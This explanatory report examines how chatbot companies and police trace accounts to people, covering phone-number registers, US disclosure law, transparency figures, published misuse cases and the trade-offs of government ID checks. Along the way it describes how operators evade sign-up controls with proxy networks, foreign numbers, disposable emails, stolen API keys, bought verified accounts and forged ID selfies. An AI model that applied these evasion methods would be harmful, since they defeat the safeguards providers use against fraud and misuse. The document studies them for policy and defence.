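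Three years after the real-name rule took effect, the ministry told companies that resell mobile service to contact all their customers with numbers beginning 170 or 171 and correct any wrong details, so it evidently still expected to find errors.

The National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国反电信网络诈骗法* (2022), a law against telecom and online fraud, prohibits unlawfully selling, renting or lending SIM cards and internet accounts, including accurately registered ones. It also prohibits helping someone else pass a real-name check. Offenders face fines of up to ten times their gains and, in serious cases, up to 15 days in detention. Carriers that fail to register customers properly can be fined up to five million yuan.

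The law also bans devices that hold SIM cards in bulk and platforms that receive verification codes in bulk. It took effect in December 2022, more than three years before the British Act. The chief executive of Infrawatch was therefore wrong to say that the United Kingdom was the only country to have outlawed SIM farms.

Chinese chatbot companies can rely on this register. A separate Chinese regulation on AI-generated text, images and video, in force since January 2023, requires providers to verify their users' real identities and allows a mobile number as one way to do so. A company can send an ordinary one-time code and trust that the carrier has checked the customer's ID, without seeing the ID itself.

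As in NIST's identity proofing, the carrier's record gives the code its value as evidence, and the police can consult that record.

If police identify a phone card as part of a case, the fraud law also lets them require internet companies to recheck accounts registered with it. The companies may then have to restrict or close those accounts, or stop the user from registering again.

Even this system identifies only the customer, who may not be the person typing. If Leo lived in China, he could still borrow his mother's phone, although Maria might then be breaking the ban on helping with real-name checks. The rule also covers only phone service within China, so if a Chinese chatbot accepts a British or American number, that number is no better evidence of identity than the British or American carrier's records.

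China has since added a way to prove identity without a phone number. The Ministry of Public Security's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), in force since July 2025, lets people apply for a state-issued online identity number that services can check without seeing the person's name.

### How a genuine number can lead to the wrong person

A reassigned phone number can lead to the wrong person, even if the customer was honest and the register is accurate. Suppose Maria confirms her number for a ChatGPT account in March 2024 and gives it up in January 2025. In June, the carrier assigns it to a stranger, Ben. When police look into Maria's account in October 2026, it still shows the old number, so a search for the number's current holder would lead them to Ben.

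If police ask the carrier who had the number in March 2024, it should name Maria, provided it still has the record. Under China's two-year rule, the carrier would have to keep her details until January 2027. After that it could delete them, leaving Ben as the only name on file.

Ben may also be unable to open his own ChatGPT account with the number because Maria has already used it. OpenAI says there is no workaround, and that people in his position must contact support or wait for a possible system update.

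A shared number causes a different mistake, because the carrier's record is up to date but several people use the number. If Maria keeps her number and she and Leo each use it for a Claude account, the carrier will identify the same subscriber for both accounts. Their home network address may not distinguish them either, since they live together. Police would have to compare email addresses, devices, login times or what each person wrote.

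The carrier's record for a work phone normally names the employer. Chinese carriers must also identify the person who arranges service for an organisation, but that may be someone in the IT department who has never used the chatbot. To identify the user, the employer would need its own record of who had the phone that day.

OpenAI requires police and other government agencies to identify the account "unambiguously" in their requests and to state the period each request covers. A phone number alone might not be enough to identify the account if it has verified several.

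### What US investigators can obtain

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets the rules on these records, mainly in the U.S. Code section *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*. The Act gives investigators three main legal tools and requires stronger justification for more intrusive requests.

| Tool | What investigators need | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
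| Subpoena | A law that authorises it, or a grand jury or trial | Name, address, phone number, network address, session times, length and type of service, and source of payment |
| Court order | Specific facts that give reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation | The same details and other records about the customer, but not what the customer wrote |
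| Search warrant | A court's finding of probable cause | All of these records and the contents of communications |

Police can therefore trace Maria with two subpoenas, one to Anthropic for her number and one to the carrier for her name. They don't need to persuade a judge that she probably committed a crime.

Investigators would normally need a warrant to read the user's conversations. The Act's wording also lets them use a subpoena or court order to get some stored content if they notify the user, although they can sometimes delay the notice. OpenAI's US company is stricter and gives conversations to US police only in response to a warrant or its equivalent.

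OpenAI and Anthropic make an exception for emergencies that threaten someone's life or safety. OpenAI asks the requesting agency to explain why it has no time to get a legal order and how the data would help. Anthropic may reject requests that it considers too broad or vague.

The Act lets investigators obtain a customer's records without telling the customer, but both companies' policy is to notify the user unless the law forbids it or an exception such as an emergency applies. OpenAI sends its notice before it discloses anything. A fraudster with several accounts who is warned about one could abandon the others, so police may seek a court order to delay the notice.

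People who are suing someone have to use OpenAI's process for civil subpoenas, which is separate from the police procedure (OpenAI, 2026). Here too, OpenAI tells the user before disclosing information when it legally can and considers it appropriate.

### The second request and foreign records

Police often learn from the chatbot company only which company to ask next. They can't subpoena the carrier about Owen's number until Anthropic gives them the number, and they can't approach the seller until they know who bought the SIM card. The carrier may delete old records while police wait for Anthropic.

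Police can ask a company to preserve the records it already has while they obtain the right legal order. The company must then keep those records for 90 days, and for another 90 if police renew the request. But police can send requests only to companies they have already identified, so a request to Anthropic on the first day doesn't preserve the phone carrier's records.

Getting a record from another country adds further delay. Foreign police often have to request it under a mutual legal assistance treaty, in which one government asks another to obtain evidence through its own courts, and this can take months. OpenAI's US company sometimes answers a foreign legal order directly, if the order would bind a company in the requesting country and disclosure is consistent with US law and human rights principles. Police may also be able to avoid the treaty procedure by using a special agreement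 between their government and the United States.

Which OpenAI company holds a user's data depends on where the user lives. People in the European Economic Area and Switzerland are customers of OpenAI Ireland. If Spanish police want the records of a user in Madrid, they normally have to go through Irish legal channels, although the company may sometimes accept a Spanish order directly. If the account has a Latvian number, they then need the carrier's records from Latvia. If the user rented that number from a seller in a country that doesn't cooperate, police may wait months for both sets of records and still not learn the user's name.

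Conflicts between countries' laws can also delay a US warrant. A company can ask the court to cancel or narrow a demand for conversations if the user is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure could break the law of a country that has a special agreement with the United States. The company normally has 14 days to ask. This procedure covers only the contents of communications, so a company can't use it to delay a request for a phone number.

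### How many requests the companies receive

Governments still request relatively little data from chatbot companies, but the number of requests is rising fast. In the table, non-content requests are for details such as names, email addresses and payment records, and content requests are for prompts and answers. The most recent OpenAI figures come from the company's *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic's transparency hub, updated in July 2026, lists no report on government requests after December 2025.

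| Company and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

The number of requests OpenAI received for non-content data rose almost elevenfold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. The increase may reflect more users, more crime involving chatbots or more police officers who know they can request this data.

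AI companies do not always disclose data when they receive a request. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 146 of its 224 non-content requests (65 per cent), 62 of its 75 content requests (83 per cent) and only one of its ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for both of its content requests but for only seven of its 20 non-content requests. It also received seven requests to preserve data.

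The companies don't publish a reason for each refusal. Some requests may have been legally invalid, and others may have concerned accounts the companies couldn't find. The companies also don't report how often they disclosed a phone number, or whether police then identified anyone.

These figures exclude US national security requests, which the companies are allowed to report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 such requests for the second half of 2025.

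Companies close far more accounts than governments ask about. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months, government requests to Anthropic for content and non-content data concerned at most 63 accounts. Many bans are for things that would not interest the police, such as using Claude from an unsupported country. But the gap is so large that governments will almost never have asked Anthropic whose phone number was on a banned account.

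## What has identified the people behind chatbot accounts?

In published cases, chatbot companies and police have usually identified users through network addresses, technical data about their requests, what they typed, or help from outsiders. Nobody credits a confirmed phone number in any of the cases below. An email address helped in one case, but it linked the account to a known hacking group, not a named person.

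To identify someone, the company usually works out which accounts belong together, then looks for something that connects them to a person or organisation. A payment card used on forty accounts may show that one customer controls them all, even if the name on the card is false.

### Anthropic's case against three Chinese laboratories

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation, which here meant training their own models on Claude's output to copy its abilities. The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts also broke its regional restrictions.

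Anthropic doesn't describe the sign-up details for these accounts. If each account had required a confirmed phone number, the operators would have needed at least 8,000 numbers under the company's current limit of three accounts per number. But some accounts may not have required one, because the operators spread their requests across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms. People who use Claude through a cloud platform sign up with that platform, so Anthropic may never see a phone number.

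Anthropic says the laboratories use proxy services, which resell access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts, so the laboratories may not have opened the accounts themselves. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

The person who entered a verification code for one of these accounts therefore probably worked for a proxy service or had bought the code. Tracing the phone number could at best have led to the reseller, so Anthropic needed other evidence to identify the laboratory.

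Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence by comparing network addresses, request metadata (such as the time of a prompt or the software that sent it) and infrastructure indicators (such as servers that several accounts had in common). In some cases, other companies had seen the same people and behaviour on their own platforms.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
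|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical traffic patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods; metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure indicators and timing that matched its public product plans |

In the DeepSeek case, Anthropic describes evidence for both steps. The payment methods and coordinated timing suggested that one operator was spreading its work across several accounts. Anthropic then used metadata to trace the accounts to particular researchers at the company. It doesn't say what the metadata contained, so it's hard to judge how strong this evidence is. An employee's username, for example, would be much stronger evidence than a time zone.

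Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. That switch alone is weak evidence of who they were, since a reseller's ordinary customers might also have switched to the newest model. The match with MiniMax's product plans is better evidence.

All of this comes from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies it accused and uses the case in its post to argue for restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. The post includes neither the metadata nor a response from the three companies, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

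### Disposable addresses in the Alibaba case

Seven months later, Anthropic gave more detail about sign-ups in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report attributes further distillation campaigns to seven Chinese companies, including the three Anthropic had publicly named in February, so naming them had evidently not stopped them.

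Anthropic linked the largest campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to the technology company Alibaba. Nearly 5,000 of the accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards (card numbers issued online that the customer can easily replace) and residential proxies (which route traffic through home internet connections). These could all help someone sign up without Anthropic learning who they were.

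When Anthropic banned these accounts, the operators quickly switched to a second pool of accounts. Some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because different companies often use the same proxy networks. Even correctly identifying the person who opened such an account would not show which company sent a particular request.

Anthropic says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to look for proxy accounts. It then tries to connect these accounts to an organisation, so it can act against the whole group instead of banning accounts one at a time.

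### Iranian users with foreign phone numbers

A confirmed phone number can be misleading about where a user is. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but the people behind three Iranian accounts used foreign phone numbers to get through registration and verification. Because of Anthropic's rules on phone numbers, the foreign numbers would have suggested a connection to a country where it offers Claude. The account holders also used VPNs, which hide a user's real network address.

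The users then repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what they did there. Some of their documents carried an institution's branding in the footer. Anthropic checked these details against public information and linked the accounts to three state propaganda bodies. It connected one of the operations to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory, using public sources and technical data from the account.

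People may tell a chatbot more than they would put in a sign-up form because the details help it do the work. For example, someone who wants a plan for a ministry has to say which ministry.

Anthropic also identified two members of a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, who probably lived in Changsha, as undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic doesn't say how it found this out, but these are the sort of details people put in a CV.

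What users write about their work can also be false. In October 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to write internal reports about their influence campaigns. WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) quotes Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, as saying that this use of AI had "helped get them caught". But the users also claimed credit for events they had not caused. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that they asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for.

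A user may boast to a manager without lying about their employer. Still, investigators need a second source for what a user says, as Anthropic had for the Iranian accounts.

### How firmly the companies attribute accounts

Anthropic tries to work out who is behind an account "where the evidence allows", according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. It sometimes states how confident it is. For example, it had high confidence that United Arab Emirates officials were connected to one influence operation, in which a file named senior officials as the work's intended readers. It had only low confidence that someone recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security.

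Some attributions are incomplete. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, after finding that the sites used the same hosting, but it could not confirm which customers had paid for the articles.

In a case in Kenya, a tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender on its platform helped Anthropic find a Claude account that was producing political posts in batches of 50. The user also wrote advertisements for retail brands and called themselves "Elkins Marketer", but Anthropic did not know their real identity.

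Outsiders can sometimes identify the people behind an account. INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which had been investigating Russian influence in the Central African Republic, alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation there, and their reporting independently confirmed who was involved.

OpenAI often attributes accounts only to a country. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that two groups of accounts "likely originated in China". Both groups wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs. OpenAI thought one group probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. Users in that group had asked ChatGPT to edit work reports about running fake social media accounts. The other group used terms typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution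 it belonged to.

Language alone is weak evidence, since Chinese speakers live all over the world. OpenAI can attribute an account more firmly when it finds the same activity somewhere else:

- OpenAI (2025) linked accounts that were developing malware to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such criminals.
- In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), it linked a group of accounts to the Russian network Rybar, whose social media accounts had published text from ChatGPT.
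- In an Iranian campaign from October 2026, a social media platform's transparency settings showed that accounts in the name of at least one fake journalist were based in Iran. OpenAI thought that someone had hired a commercial firm to run the campaign, but could not identify the firm.

In a phishing case that OpenAI published in October 2025, a reused email address helped OpenAI connect the accounts to activity that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity track as UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388. OpenAI also had other evidence, including the users' interest in Taiwan's semiconductor industry and code that resembled known malware. UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388 are labels for hacking groups, so the address had not led to a person's name.

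The address was useful because someone else had already connected it to phishing. A fresh disposable address would not have left this connection.

### When someone else sends the requests

Correctly identifying an account's owner does not always identify the person who wrote the requests. Anthropic found that Moonshot had been forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

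One customer, probably connected to China's army, uploaded surveillance data about one person. The customer thought they were using Kimi and could not have known that Claude was answering. The text pointed to the customer even though the account belonged to an unrelated proxy network.

Smaller resellers create the same problem. One reseller opened a Claude account with a randomly generated email address and shared the account with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used it to write a grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox, and the application described work at a state-associated laboratory. The reseller's logins led Anthropic to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. Neither the email address nor the logins could identify the customer who wrote the application.

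Criminals also steal API keys from paying customers. A French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties used only stolen keys for a month, and rotated them so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Anthropic warns that this makes the activity appear to come from the keys' legitimate owners.

If police asked Anthropic who owned one of those accounts, the company might give them an accurate name, phone number and payment record for an innocent business. Police would need to compare the times, network addresses and content of individual requests to tell the thief's from the owner's.

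### The Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to CP24 (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. The company did not tell the police at the time because it saw no credible and imminent plan for violence.

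The attacker had also used a second ChatGPT account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police. OpenAI's existing system for detecting banned users who try to return had missed her.

O'Leary doesn't say when the attacker opened the second account or what details she gave for either one. CP24 describes the second account as a way around the ban, but if the attacker opened it before June 2025, a check on new accounts could not have caught it.

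OpenAI could have matched the two accounts by phone number if it had required one for each and the attacker had used the same number. But OpenAI has dropped its general phone requirement, so she may not have needed a number for the second account. She could also have borrowed one, as Leo did.

OpenAI found the second account after police had released her name, so it did not have to identify an unknown user. It may have found the name itself on the account, or an email address or payment record connected to it, but the letter doesn't include this detail.

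Companies can sometimes recognise a returning user by their behaviour, even if every sign-up detail is new. In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts to produce false news. Each time, their software requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 descriptions for images. Anthropic expected this person to return and built tools to detect the same behaviour. Someone who has ordinary conversations on different subjects would be harder to recognise.

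Providers also have to detect banned users who return. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave researchers in unsupported regions covert access to Claude. The operator regained access within days and was soon using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

Police can also connect a person to an account through the person's phone or computer. Canadian police told reporters they were reviewing electronic devices in the Tumbler Ridge investigation, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). If someone is logged in to a chatbot on their phone, the phone links the account to them without help from a phone company. A shared device, such as Leo's laptop, is less conclusive.

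### The first known US warrant for ChatGPT data

US investigators have also used the text of a conversation to find an account. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes a federal investigation into the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. Homeland Security Investigations agents had been looking for him since 2019 but did not know who he was. He was suspected of helping to run at least 15 sites, according to heise online's *Precedent*.

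The administrator told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and shared some of his prompts and the answers. Investigators included two prompts and ChatGPT's responses in their warrant application. They asked OpenAI for the user's other conversations, the names and addresses on any relevant accounts, and payment data. They did not need a phone number, email address or username to specify whose data they wanted.

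Pfefferkorn thinks a false match is highly unlikely because the warrant covered only an account with a specific prompt and specific, lengthy responses. ChatGPT can word its answer to the same question differently each time, so a long answer may identify a conversation much better than the question does.

Less careful requests could expose many innocent people. Pfefferkorn compares them with warrants that require Google to identify everyone who searched for a street address. Those people might include an arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver. She asks whether judges would approve similar warrants for ChatGPT prompts, and how OpenAI would apply its rule that a request must identify an account unambiguously.

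She also asks how far back OpenAI can search conversations for particular text, and how difficult that is. Investigators can find an account this way only if OpenAI still has the conversation and can search for it.

OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet, and the government arrested a suspect. It is unclear how much the spreadsheet contributed. heise online's headline says that US authorities identified the suspect with ChatGPT data, but Pfefferkorn's fuller account says the spreadsheet's contents are unknown. The administrator may also have revealed other details about himself to the undercover agent.

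Damien Diggs, a former US attorney, expects "a lot more warrants like" this one (quoted in Winston & Strawn, *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence*, 2025). But many warrants for chatbot data will not have to identify anyone. In an FBI case involving xAI's chatbot Grok, agents already knew the suspect and could tell xAI whose account they wanted (Stanford CIS, 2026). The data could then help show what the suspect had done.

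### The cases compared

| Case | Known about sign-up | What helped identify the user | Reported role of phone or email | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Fraudulent accounts; no contact details described | Network addresses, metadata, infrastructure and industry partners | None | Three companies, and specific researchers at DeepSeek |
| Alibaba | Disposable email addresses and virtual cards | Metadata and irregular activity, in Anthropic's general description | Email helped to hide the operators | One company |
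| Iranian propaganda | Foreign phone numbers | Users' own statements, document footers and public sources | Phone numbers pointed abroad | Three institutions and one official |
| Kenyan political posts | Not described | A tip from OpenAI, which helped to find the account | None | User not identified |
| Phishing, October 2025 | At least one email address | Targets, language, malware and a reused address | Email supported the link | Overlap with known hacking groups |
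| Tumbler Ridge | Not described | The attacker's name, after police released it | None | Second account found after the attack |
| US warrant | Not described | Prompts and answers shared with an undercover agent | None | Account data disclosed; suspect arrested |

These cases probably make attribution look more successful than it usually is, because a company has more to publish when it knows who was responsible. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose these over others banned in the same period because it had enough detail to assess them thoroughly. Anthropic also says the cases in its September report are notable and novel, not typical misuse. Almost none of the millions of accounts the company bans appear in a published case.

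Phone numbers may have been useful even though they don't appear in the published evidence, because companies keep some evidence private. In a case about fake dating apps, Anthropic gave certain identifiers only to Apple and Google. The term "request metadata" could also cover many kinds of information. A company might not want to reveal that a shared phone number had helped connect several accounts, because other operators would then know to use separate numbers.

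Threat reports also concentrate on governments, organised criminals and companies that try hard to hide. Someone who commits a small fraud through an account linked to their own phone contract would be much easier to trace, but an AI company would have little reason to write a threat report about them.

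## Would checking government ID give better attribution?

In the published cases, nobody credits a confirmed phone number with identifying a chatbot user, so a company that wants to identify its users might ask for government ID instead. Anthropic and OpenAI already ask some users for it. An ID check can link a legal name to an account without help from a phone carrier. But the name belongs to the person who passed the check, and someone else may use the account later.

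### Who has to show ID

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* called Claude the first major AI chatbot to do so. According to an August 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may be asked for ID when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. They need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept scans, screenshots, digital licences or temporary paper documents.

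Persona, an outside identity-checking company, runs the check and keeps the images. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy or store them. Anthropic also decides how long Persona keeps them. The Miami Herald reported that Anthropic's spokesperson did not say when they are deleted.

A new privacy policy covering these checks took effect on 8 July 2026. It applies only to the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. ConductAtlas's line-by-line comparison of the old and new texts shows that Anthropic added a passage on "Verification Data". This can include the user's ID number and date of birth, a photo or video of the user, and a facial geometry template (measurements that software uses to recognise a face).

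It isn't clear how many people the ID requirement affects. In June, Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said that the policy applied to a small subset of users whose accounts had been flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal (SC Media, *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*, 2026). The August help page describes a wider use, since someone who wants a particular capability may not have been flagged.

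In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign users from two new Claude models. Anthropic had no immediate way to verify who its users were, so it withdrew both models entirely, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. Even checking every user's ID might not have identified the foreign users, because many driving licences don't show nationality.

OpenAI has been checking some customers' ID for longer. In April 2025 it introduced a check for organisations that wanted its advanced models through the API, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported. By October 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* listed identity checks, business checks or both as possible conditions for certain products, features and models. OpenAI also "occasionally" asks users for a copy of their ID to confirm that they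 are eligible for its services, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

OpenAI sets its strictest requirements for security researchers who want cyber capabilities that it restricts on ordinary accounts. They must pass a government ID check, and OpenAI also considers other signs, such as the condition of their device. Since 1 September 2026, individual members of the trusted cyber access program have also had to log in with a hardware passkey, a physical device that holds a secret login credential. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the ID connects a person to the account, while the passkey protects the account at later logins.

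Both companies also check some users' ages, but these checks reveal much less. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes how people who appear to be under 18 can prove their age with just a selfie through another company, Yoti. Yoti deletes the images after the check and tells Anthropic only whether the person passed.

ChatGPT estimates users' ages from their behaviour, including the topics they discuss and the times they log in. An adult mistaken for a teenager can correct the error by submitting an ID or selfie to Persona. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the ID or selfie, according to a November 2026 copy of its *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. In some places the law requires an age check. In Italy, OpenAI can deactivate the account of a user who misses the deadline for the check, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*

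| Check | Who has to take it | What the chatbot company can see | Who keeps the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude identity check | Some users and organisations | The ID and any selfie, through Persona | Persona, for a period Anthropic sets |
| Claude age check | People who appear to be under 18 | Pass or fail | Nobody; Yoti deletes them after the check |
| OpenAI identity check | People who want certain products, models or cyber capabilities, and occasionally others | Not stated | Not stated |
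| ChatGPT age check | Users in some places, and adults who want teen protections removed | Date of birth or an age estimate | Persona, for up to seven days |

An investigator would gain little from the age checks. Neither company would have an identity document to hand over, and although a date of birth can support other evidence about a suspect, many people share the same one.

### What ID adds to the chain

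An identity check is more useful because it skips most of the steps needed to trace an account to a person. Police who traced Owen's rented number might identify only the seller. If he had shown his own passport, they could ask Anthropic for his name.

ID checks would also help police avoid the problem of recycled phone numbers, because governments don't reassign one person's passport to another. They would improve attribution most in countries where people can buy a SIM card anonymously, and less where carriers must already check ID.

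US police might be able to get the name with a subpoena. They might need a court order for the passport image, because the Stored Communications Act doesn't list photographs of documents among the details a subpoena can obtain. They would also have to request the image before Persona deleted it.

ID checks can also limit how many accounts one person holds. OpenAI lets an individual verify only one account or organisation, and warns that further attempts may lead to blocked access. In 2025, it let each ID verify one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year. If each ID could verify only one account, the proxy network that ran more than 20,000 Claude accounts at once would have needed ID documents from more than 20,000 people, and these are harder to collect than SIM cards.

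In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the research firm Forrester expects ID checks to make it easier to connect accounts and to deter some hackers. But a check that deters someone can also leave them unidentified. If Anthropic flags Owen's account and asks for his passport, he can abandon the account and open another. Anthropic has stopped one account but still doesn't know his name. Most of the people who complete the check will be those who don't mind being identified.

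### Borrowed and forged documents

A borrowed document is harder to use than a borrowed phone number if the company also asks for a selfie. Leo couldn't pass as his mother, Maria, with only her driving licence, because his face wouldn't match the photograph. But Maria could take the selfie herself and then hand him the account. If the company asked only for a document, Leo might not need her help.

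Forgery is a more serious threat when someone wants many accounts. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) warn in *Personhood credentials* that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a supposed driving licence. People can also buy photographs of real passport holders posing with their documents. In the United States, a company can pay to check licence details through the association of state motor vehicle departments, but the service doesn't compare the photograph with the one on record.

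Anthropic and OpenAI try to prevent such tricks by refusing scans and screenshots, and by asking some people for a selfie. Adler and colleagues wrote before either company introduced its check, so their warning doesn't show how often a forgery would get past Persona. Neither company publishes an error rate or says whether Persona confirms an individual's document with the authority that issued it.

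### What happens after the check

Someone who can't pass an ID check may be able to buy an account from someone who has passed one. The internet security company DomainTools surveyed websites that claim to sell accounts, and its *SecuritySnack* (2026) describes a trade in accounts that have already passed know-your-customer checks. One Chinese-language wholesaler advertised TikTok accounts as "real-name verified", which DomainTools took to imply that they had cleared China's national ID system.

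That site listed accounts at 23.30 yuan (about $3.20) each, though the verified ones may have had a different price. If they were sold at that price, a verified account cost about 12 times the average price of receiving a code on a US phone number. That would make some bulk schemes too expensive, but it would deter few fraudsters.

The evidence about chatbots is thinner. A Vietnamese-language shop in the survey offered ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok accounts, but DomainTools' description doesn't suggest that they had passed an ID check. DomainTools also examined advertisements rather than buying accounts, so it can't show that the sellers deliver what they promise. Still, if criminals can buy verified accounts for other services, sellers could start offering verified chatbot accounts once an ID check makes them worth more.

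A bought account may give police a lead, because the seller had to show ID. But the seller could have used a middleman and might know nothing about the buyer. A stolen account is less useful to police, because the name on it belongs to another victim, who may have verified it honestly before a hacker took it.

DomainTools recommends demanding further proof when someone logs in from a new region on a different device and immediately changes the recovery email address. A chatbot company could then ask for a new selfie and compare it with the original, if Persona still had it. Hardware passkeys make an account much harder to steal over the internet, but they don't prevent an owner from selling it, since the owner can mail the device to the buyer along with the password.

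Someone else can use a verified account without buying or stealing it. If Leo's sister uses his open laptop, the ID check on his account links her questions to his name. The company would have to check the user's face repeatedly to rule this out, and even then she could dictate a prompt while he typed.

Resellers create the same confusion on a much larger scale. One employee could verify an account and forward requests from hundreds of customers who had never shown ID. According to the website Botcrawl, OpenAI acknowledges that it can see less about the user and the purpose of a request when access comes through another company's platform.

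### The case against asking everyone for ID

These gaps weaken the argument for universal checks, which would also exclude some people even if every name were accurate. Some have no valid document, or only a temporary or digital one that the companies refuse. OpenAI accepts ID only from countries and territories on its list, so some people's passports don't qualify. In the forum thread *Organization Verification Policy*, a user asked whether a Russian passport would rule someone out wherever they lived.

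Honest mistakes can also prevent people from verifying. On the same forum, ryanlldridge described submitting a screen capture instead of a photograph of the physical document. OpenAI rejected it and then listed verification on its website as unavailable to the user's organisation. Anthropic offers several attempts and a way to contact its staff. OpenAI says nobody can manually override a result, although people who fail can keep their existing access.

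An ID check also creates data worth stealing. The Miami Herald points out that people can't change their faces the way they can change a leaked password. Whether or not Persona has ever had a breach, millions of people would depend on its security for as long as it kept their images. Discord, a chat service, expanded its age checks to include face scans and ID, then delayed a wider rollout after users objected.

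Legal demands are a separate risk because they can expose users without a breach. Police who obtain a phone number still have to trace it to a person, and they may give up before they find a name. With ID on file, the company can immediately put a name to every conversation on the account. If a judge approved a request for everyone who asked ChatGPT a particular question, police would receive government ID for each of them, including those who had done nothing wrong.

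Anthropic's help page and privacy policy don't quite match on when it can share verification data. On its help page, Anthropic promises to give this data to outsiders only in response to valid legal process, apart from the companies that help it prevent fraud. Its July privacy policy lets it share personal data if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary, for example to prevent serious harm or deal with fraud. The previous policy also allowed some disclosures without a legal order, so the new wording may not be much broader. But a user can't tell from these texts which rule would apply to a passport in an emergency.

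Many of the people with the most to lose from being identified are people nobody would want to deter. A woman planning to leave a violent husband might ask a chatbot about shelters and bank accounts. A teacher might ask about an illness, or a migrant about an expired visa. They may trust the chatbot company and still worry about a court case or a future government. Adler and colleagues similarly note that anonymity on the internet lets people under oppressive governments express opinions without fear of retribution. If users don't ask because they would have to give their names, promising them confidentiality later doesn't make up for the help they missed.

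Forrester expects some users to respond to ID checks by moving to companies that don't require them, or by running a model on their own computers. Someone planning a fraud has more reason to do this than an ordinary user. Checking everyone's ID could therefore collect the names of many harmless people while driving away some of the criminals it was meant to identify.

### Checks only for risky uses

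The best reply to these objections is to ask for ID only when the use is dangerous enough to justify it. Forrester compares a simple chatbot question to a web search, which nobody expects to need a passport for, but banks and hospitals have long checked identity before high-risk transactions.

OpenAI's cyber programme follows this approach, and users who refuse the extra security can keep using ChatGPT with standard access. OpenAI has since renamed the programme Daybreak Access and divided it into tiers, according to its help page *Trusted Access for Cyber*. Security researchers are also more likely than most users to accept the check, because their work often already requires proof of authorisation.

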